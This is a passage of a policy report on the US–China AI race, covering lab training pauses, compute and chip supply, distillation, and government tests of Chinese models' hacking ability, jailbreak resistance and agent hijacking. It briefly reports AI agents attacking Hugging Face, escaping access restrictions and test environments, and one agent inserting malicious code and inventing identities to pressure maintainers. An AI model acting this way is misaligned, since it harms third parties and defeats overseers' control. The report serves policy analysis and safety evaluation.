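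Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumed China would let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war to prevent it. He also assumed that Beijing would then accept American terms, or that the United States could disarm it without unbearable losses. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in the United States. Their most practical objection is that Washington has to want to use its lead to improve safety. In the model the leader does this automatically, because it gains nothing from winning by more than it has to. A real government or company might prefer to get further ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people intended.

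### The pauses of 2026

The American incidents of 2026 were a partial test of this view. After OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), it also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

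OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests.

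No law or treaty required the companies to pause, and each had a close rival, so competition clearly doesn't make caution impossible. The pauses also partly support the idea that a lead leaves room for caution. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, a two-week pause uses up less than a tenth of the American lead. The two companies risked losing more ground to each other, but that risk was smaller because both had had incidents and both slowed down within a few weeks.

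But the pauses don't show that competition had been harmless until then. Teams in the model know exactly how safe they are, whereas OpenAI found out in July that its precautions were much weaker than it had thought. When it paused, it was correcting a mistake that the race may have contributed to. The companies also stopped only after something had gone wrong. That worked because the damage was limited, but it would be little use after a catastrophe.

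Neither government turned these pauses into a general slowdown. After Amodei called for one on 12 September, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies held accountable but also stressed staying ahead (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, citing Reuters). This response fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument quite well, since politicians cited China as a reason not to make the companies slow down even when the companies themselves were asking to. China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's plan, and in December the government adviser Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow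 Frontier Research*).

Many Chinese engineers were hostile too. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) quotes Ronny He of MiniMax asking why Americans always get to set the game and change the rules. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that people who already have resources can withstand a pause, unlike people still building their careers. He feared that a general pause would shut newer companies out of the frontier before they could compete. Zhang posted this on 11 September, the day before Amodei proposed combining a slowdown with tighter chip controls, so dropping the controls would probably not have changed his mind.

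## What sets the pace of Chinese AI development

Zhang was writing about people who lack resources, and Chinese AI companies lack computing power most of all. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development. Chinese models have nevertheless stayed within months of the best American ones. How long they can keep doing so affects how much time an American lead provides and how soon Chinese companies will have to handle agents as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

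### The compute gap

The largest Chinese models of 2025 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max, less than OpenAI used for GPT-4 two and a half years earlier. The last column of the table gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Qwen3-Max | Score |
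|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 | 125.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 33 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 4.4 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 0.3 | 145.1 |

Training GPT-5 took about three times as much compute as the round figure of 2 × 10^25, and training Grok 4 took about 25 times as much. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Grok 4's training run is the largest Epoch AI knows of, but the compute used to train the best models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some 2026 models have probably used more.

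The scores don't follow compute very closely. Grok 4 used nearly 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only about two points higher, though Epoch AI thinks Grok was inefficient for its size. A single training run is also a small part of what a developer spends. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, and Epoch AI estimates that only a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments and for generating training data.

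The total number of chips in each country is therefore a better guide. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Analysts usually measure this power in H100-equivalents, named after a processor Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of that of the largest American site.

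### How many months behind

The capability lag is how long ago the leader's models first reached the follower's current score. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so China was about eight months behind. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. These scores are quite uncertain. Qwen3-Max's score could plausibly be as low as 139.8, about the level of DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, or as high as 153.2, close to the best American model at the time.

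Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a shorter lag of four months since January 2026, slightly longer than in October 2025, but this is the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, regardless of country. That differs slightly from a comparison between countries, since Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3-Max and OpenAI has published the weights of a smaller model. People often treat the two comparisons as the same because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

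The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capability. The lag may be longer in hacking than on general tests because developers can train for well-known tests, whereas breaking into a computer network takes a long series of steps that are harder to practise from published questions.

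These figures exclude models that companies have not released publicly. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so Chinese developers are further behind the best American models than the figures show. The lag behind publicly available models is still the useful measure for assessing the risk of criminals using an open-weight model, because it shows roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

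Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much comparisons between Chinese and American models depend on the choice of tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took the release as proof that China can close the gap quickly, though it added that newer American models might reopen it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on the 35 tests Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, and Kimi K3 still lost to Fable 5, the best American model, on about two thirds of them. Earlier in the year, Tang Jie of Zhipu had said that the gap might be widening.

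### Getting more from each chip

Mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of a model for each word, account for much of the reduction in training computation. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, and it took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Using every parameter for every word of the same training data would have taken about 5 × 10^25 operations, nearly as many as GPT-5 took. That model would probably have been somewhat better, so the real efficiency gain is less than tenfold.

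Less precise arithmetic helps in a similar way, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers and twice as many on 4-bit ones.

American developers can use all of these methods too. Epoch AI argues that a method narrows the gap only if it helps companies with few chips more than companies with many. If both get twice as much out of each chip, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Engineers who are short of chips may try risky ideas that a richer company would avoid, but they can test fewer ideas. Some inventions help larger models more. American companies can also hire many of the best people. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI concludes that companies with few chips are unlikely to innovate faster than the leaders.

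Copying a proven method is easier than inventing one. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 followed within months and took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's guess for o1. Within seven months, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But a new training run might take three months even if the copier knows what to do, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't get everything they need by copying.

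### What distillation can explain

American companies say Chinese developers have made progress by training their models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using millions of exchanges with Claude this way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns, run through networks of accounts that hide who is asking. China denies the accusations.

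Distillation works, but a small model can learn a narrow skill this way much more easily than broad knowledge. DeepSeek trained a series of smaller models on R1's answers. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 84 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97 per cent for R1. It correctly answered 34 per cent of a set of difficult science questions, compared with 72 per cent for R1.

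Distillation also doesn't take much data. Other developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the compute a developer needs several times over, though probably not tenfold, which makes it the best single explanation of how Chinese companies keep up. If the saving were fourfold, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would still need two and a half times as much as it has to match that rival.

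Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning. A model that works through long tasks in a changing environment needs to learn from its own attempts, which takes chips and a lot of engineering. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan argues that distillation explains only part of China's progress, citing innovations that Chinese laboratories have published and American researchers recognise as real. His evidence shows that Chinese researchers are good, but not how much worse their models would be without Claude's answers. The ChinaTalk estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American help covers every kind of copying, so distillation accounts for only part of the difference that help makes.

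### Chips made in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power in total, about 880,000 H100-equivalents compared with Nvidia's 23 million.

One reason is that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, because the United States and its allies block their sale. It has to use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which costs more and spoils more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. Larger chips are more likely to contain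 flaws, which is probably why Huawei has reduced each piece of silicon from 665 square millimetres to about 400.

High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit. It consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories were making very little of it at the start of 2026. Half of Huawei's chips for the year use slower memory, which suits them to one stage of running a finished model. Another 430,000 depend mostly on a stock of Samsung memory that Epoch AI expects to run out during the year. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 chips.

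Cambricon also supplies AI chips and plans to deliver 500,000 in 2026. Chan reports that SMIC and other manufacturers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. Huawei connects 384 chips into a single system, while Nvidia's comparable unit has 72. The larger number makes up for some of the weakness of each chip, though the system uses more electricity. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

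### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

American chips fill much of the gap. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, describes as the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. The following January, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued a rule to review such sales case by case rather than presume refusal (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Officials have since approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to a Fortune commentary reprinted by ChinaTechNews, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

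If those were all H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, they would provide as much computing power as everything Huawei makes in 2026. But approval doesn't guarantee delivery, and Beijing has limited H200 imports.

Smugglers bring in a comparable amount. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The estimate draws on two methods. One adds up known allegations, from a college student with six chips to American prosecutors' claim that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth, and adjusts for false claims and undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each one seemed to sell. The two methods gave roughly 530,000 and 700,000.

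The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring, but both depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected, and the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. In 2023 the American government barred the export of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule didn't expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates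 that renting supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power. If so, and if a third of the chips inside China are smuggled, about half of the computing power Chinese companies use comes from smuggling or renting.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule against this kind of renting. Suppliers and data centres now need a licence if they know that a site anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

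The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also covers a foreign company that uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

A cluster just under the limit would still be useful. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If 750 of them each ran at a fifth of that speed in practice, they could repeat R1's training run in about five months, but they would need 19 months for a run the size of Qwen3-Max's. The rule will therefore probably hurt companies at the frontier most. A developer could try to spread its work over several sites, but the rule counts linked data centres together.

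The rule's legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise companies that its controls didn't cover providing computing power as a service. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed them. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by December. The bureau now says that its 2023 rule banned these rentals all along.

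### When Beijing turns chips away

China has also restricted American chips other than the H200. IFP reports that after the US allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, ostensibly to get companies to use domestic chips. This pursuit of self-reliance conflicts directly with China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

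Switching from Nvidia to Huawei chips slows developers down because Huawei's software is much less mature, and engineers have to rewrite and debug programs that already worked. By mid-2025 developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware, according to RAND. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek's existing models still relied mostly on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

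In return, Huawei gets customers, whose complaints help it improve its software. Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90 per cent or more before 2023. American export controls caused some of that shift by removing Nvidia's best products from the market. A government that expects Washington to cut it off again could reasonably accept weaker models for a few years in exchange for a chip industry of its own.

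The policy isn't consistent, though. China has no law against selling smuggled chips, and the Fortune commentary cites a New York Times report that the Ministry of State Security has made getting around American controls a national priority. One possible explanation for the inconsistency is that smuggled chips do less harm to Huawei than legal ones would. Smuggled chips can cost up to twice the normal price and come without Nvidia's support, so few companies would build their whole business on them. But legal H200s in large numbers could take over the market.

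### AI that helps to build AI

Chinese companies and laboratories also use AI to speed up their research. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system in September 2025 that records how its agents use tools and feeds the records directly into training. The institute says the system also found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days.

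Both claims come from the organisations themselves, and neither measures how much faster research is going. A programmer whose tools write 80 per cent of the code may still spend most of the week deciding what to build and finding out why it fails. A design that works in a small test may fail in a large model, and testing it at that scale takes a lot of computing power.

Neither organisation called its work recursive self-improvement, the term for AI that repeatedly builds better versions of itself. Zilan Qian, writing in ChinaTalk, thinks this reflects different ideas about AGI more than a wish to hide the work. Many Chinese scientists agree with Zhipu's Zhang Peng that AGI needs a body, so they see automated programming as a useful tool rather than the main route to AGI. She also suspects the chip shortage makes this theory attractive, since China has plenty of robots and factories. Analysts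 who search Chinese speeches for mentions of self-improvement could therefore miss the work.

Automated research could widen the gap, as Anthropic expects, even if each country's share of the world's chips stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from automating research so far were noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

Chip production will probably also hold China back until about 2028. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Chinese memory makers are catching up: Nvidia should have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. By then, however, Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Huawei would produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia if it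 used Chinese memory alone. If China also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it makes, that share would still be only about 11 per cent. Money is also short, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

The gap could close faster if Beijing let in the H200s that Washington has approved, if the rule on renting failed in court, or if somebody found a method that was as important as reasoning but needed little computing power. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years and is much less sure after that. Huawei plans to stack the layers of its processors from 2030, which would let it fit in more transistors without the machines it can't buy. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of one of those machines, though it is probably years from producing chips for sale.

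## How safe Chinese models and their developers prove in tests

If Chinese developers stay a few months behind the best American ones, their models will soon be able to do what American models can do today. How much harm follows depends partly on whether the models help people who want to cause it. Tests of Chinese models measure three things that people often confuse:

- *Dangerous capability* is what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, such as breaking into a company's network.
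- *Resistance to misuse* is how reliably a model refuses such requests and ignores strangers who try to take it over.
- *Political censorship* is how closely a model's answers follow the Communist Party's line.

A weak model that obeys every criminal may do less damage than a strong one that refuses nine requests in ten.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 sets of tests.

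In hacking and software engineering, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in resistance to misuse was much wider. CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests using a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of the requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent.

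CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. In the political tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the Party's false or misleading claims as the American models did.

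Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The worrying results were the ones on jailbreaking and hijacking. DeepSeek's weakness at hacking was, if anything, good for security, because a model that is worse at hacking is also less useful to a criminal.

### Hacking ability in 2026

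Zhipu released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to almost the same conclusion with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that take deep expertise. GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. For most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

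AISI also has a longer test, "The Last Ones", set in a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got further, reaching step 17 on average and completing the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two best models in earlier tests had completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

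The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in software that Google's Chrome browser uses. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome of an attack, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. A real network would often be harder to attack than the simulated one used in the test, which has no defenders and where nothing happens when a model sets off an alarm.

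The Chinese models are also cheaper to run. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised rates, one full run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The lower price wouldn't help much against a network that V4-Pro can't break into, but it would help a criminal who wanted to try thousands of badly protected ones.

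### How readily the models help

GLM-5.2 refused far more than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with hacking, all clearly malicious or unauthorised. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. With so few requests, each answer moves the compliance rate by more than three percentage points, but the rate is still far below the 94 per cent for DeepSeek's R1-0528.

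GLM-5.2 behaved differently when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no openly malicious wording, and it refused none of them. Security engineers write the same kind of attack code to check their own systems, so a developer that blocks these requests to stop criminals will also block some defenders.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models and gave more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test can't show how much they would help someone make a weapon.

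GLM-5.2's strongest result was its resistance to hijacking. CAISI placed the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and none of 31 published attacks worked. An automated system then devised new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models.

No developer has solved the problem of agent hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once.

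Other Chinese models had weaker safeguards than GLM-5.2. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that attacks on V4-Pro's safeguards succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time, while the model's answers stayed nearly as useful as usual. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks AISI and CAISI asked for.

A model can also misbehave without being asked to. In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American research company, said that Kimi K3 had broken out of a closed test environment (Insurance Journal, 2026). The company was using free software from AISI, which took no part in the test. AISI said that Frontier Security had offered no evidence and that the problems came from how the company had set up the software.

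Kimi K3 didn't try to break into anyone else's systems, whereas American models have. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during one of its tests. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the people running it.

### Censorship depends on the language

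In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for political censorship by asking it about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has a position. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

The model's censorship is a problem for readers who want to know what happened in Chinese history, but it doesn't affect whether the model would help someone attack a power grid. Moonshot may not have trained for all of it, because the model also learned from Chinese texts that censors had already filtered. CAISI's 2026 reports on V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 don't score censorship, which makes them easier to read as technical assessments.

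### Models without their filters

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. When CAISI tested safeguards in 2026, it left the American companies' filters on but ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models from their published weights, without filters. It had also run DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

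A criminal can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, so CAISI tested something close to what a criminal would use. The test may even have made the model look safer than it is, because CAISI didn't alter the weights to remove the refusals, as a criminal could. But the comparison is unfair as a test of how carefully Zhipu runs its own online service, and CAISI warns that tests of that service might give different results.

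For DeepSeek there is better evidence. FAR.AI carried out its attacks through the company's official service, so missing filters can't explain why they worked.

CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' filters when they tested hacking ability, to measure the most each model could do. The Kimi K3 report therefore compares the models' abilities, but it doesn't show whether the American models would have refused the tasks.

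### Evaluators with an interest in the result

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and its duties include looking for "malign foreign influence". It also keeps some of its tests secret, so outsiders can't check them.

Secret tests have an advantage, since developers can't train their models for them. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about two months behind the best American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on a list of tests that CAISI had fixed in advance.

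On CAISI's scale for comparing models, the chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese models. It found that V4-Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven sets of tests, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts well. AISI belongs to an American ally, but it used many of its own tasks and reached similar conclusions about hacking. National interest probably affects which tests CAISI runs, and how politicians describe them, more than it affects the scores.

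It may also affect which models get attention, though not always to China's disadvantage. Between July and late October 2026, AISI published several studies of misbehaviour by American models, but its list of posts shows no further evaluation of a Chinese model. AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 more fully once Moonshot published the weights.

### Chinese tests and promises

Chinese institutes, which have no reason to favor the United States, have also found serious risks in Chinese models. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published safety ratings for 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates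 Chinese writing on AI. The other two were presumably high-risk. The academy leaves out the models' names in most of its results, so a hospital choosing between them can't tell which ones to avoid.

That same month Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as hacking, manipulation and self-copying, and found that none had crossed a red line. It couldn't rule out that most had already crossed a yellow line for biological and chemical risks. These 2025 results are older than GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they are of little use in judging the hacking ability that worries AISI. Concordia AI has since set up a platform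 to monitor risks from Chinese and foreign models.

Chinese companies have also made promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu signed an international pledge to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which risks would be intolerable and what the company would do about them. That December, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that included testing their models for dangers. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not published safety frameworks by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

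### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts looked at 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded every company from A to F in each area, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The table shows the overall results and four of the six areas.

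| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta (US) | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (China) | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D |
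| xAI (US) | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The biggest gap is between the top three companies and everyone else. The gap between Meta and xAI, which average 0.99, and the three Chinese companies, which average 0.74, is much smaller. Moonshot and MiniMax are not included.

Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, an area that includes how models score on public safety tests. Both Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, where the experts looked for evidence that a company tests for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders do so. Zhipu, for example, published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking, as CAISI noted. It may have run such tests privately, and Chinese companies also have to satisfy regulators before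 they launch a public chatbot, but outsiders can't give credit for unpublished results.

The grades depend heavily on disclosure in other ways. The experts worked mostly from public documents and a survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's indicators include taking part in its survey and supporting an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Six of the seven experts work in North America or Britain, and the seventh, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing.

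A good grade doesn't mean a company is safe. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By August, the two highest-graded companies had the most publicly known incidents. The experts also gave low grades to the companies' plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, with a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, a D for Google DeepMind and an F for the other six. The four highest-graded companies had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

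### Nationality, open weights, money or disclosure

Nationality explains the censorship but explains the other results poorly. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had, although all of them come from Chinese companies. The only European company graded came last, and xAI, an American company, failed.

Much of the lasting danger comes from open release, because anyone can remove the refusals from a published model, whether OpenAI's gpt-oss or Kimi K3. But open release doesn't explain why a common jailbreak worked so easily on R1-0528. CAISI's American comparison group included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. If the 8 per cent figure is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32 per cent of the requests, even if the other three answered none. An open-weight model can therefore refuse far more than R1-0528 did, at least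 until somebody alters it.

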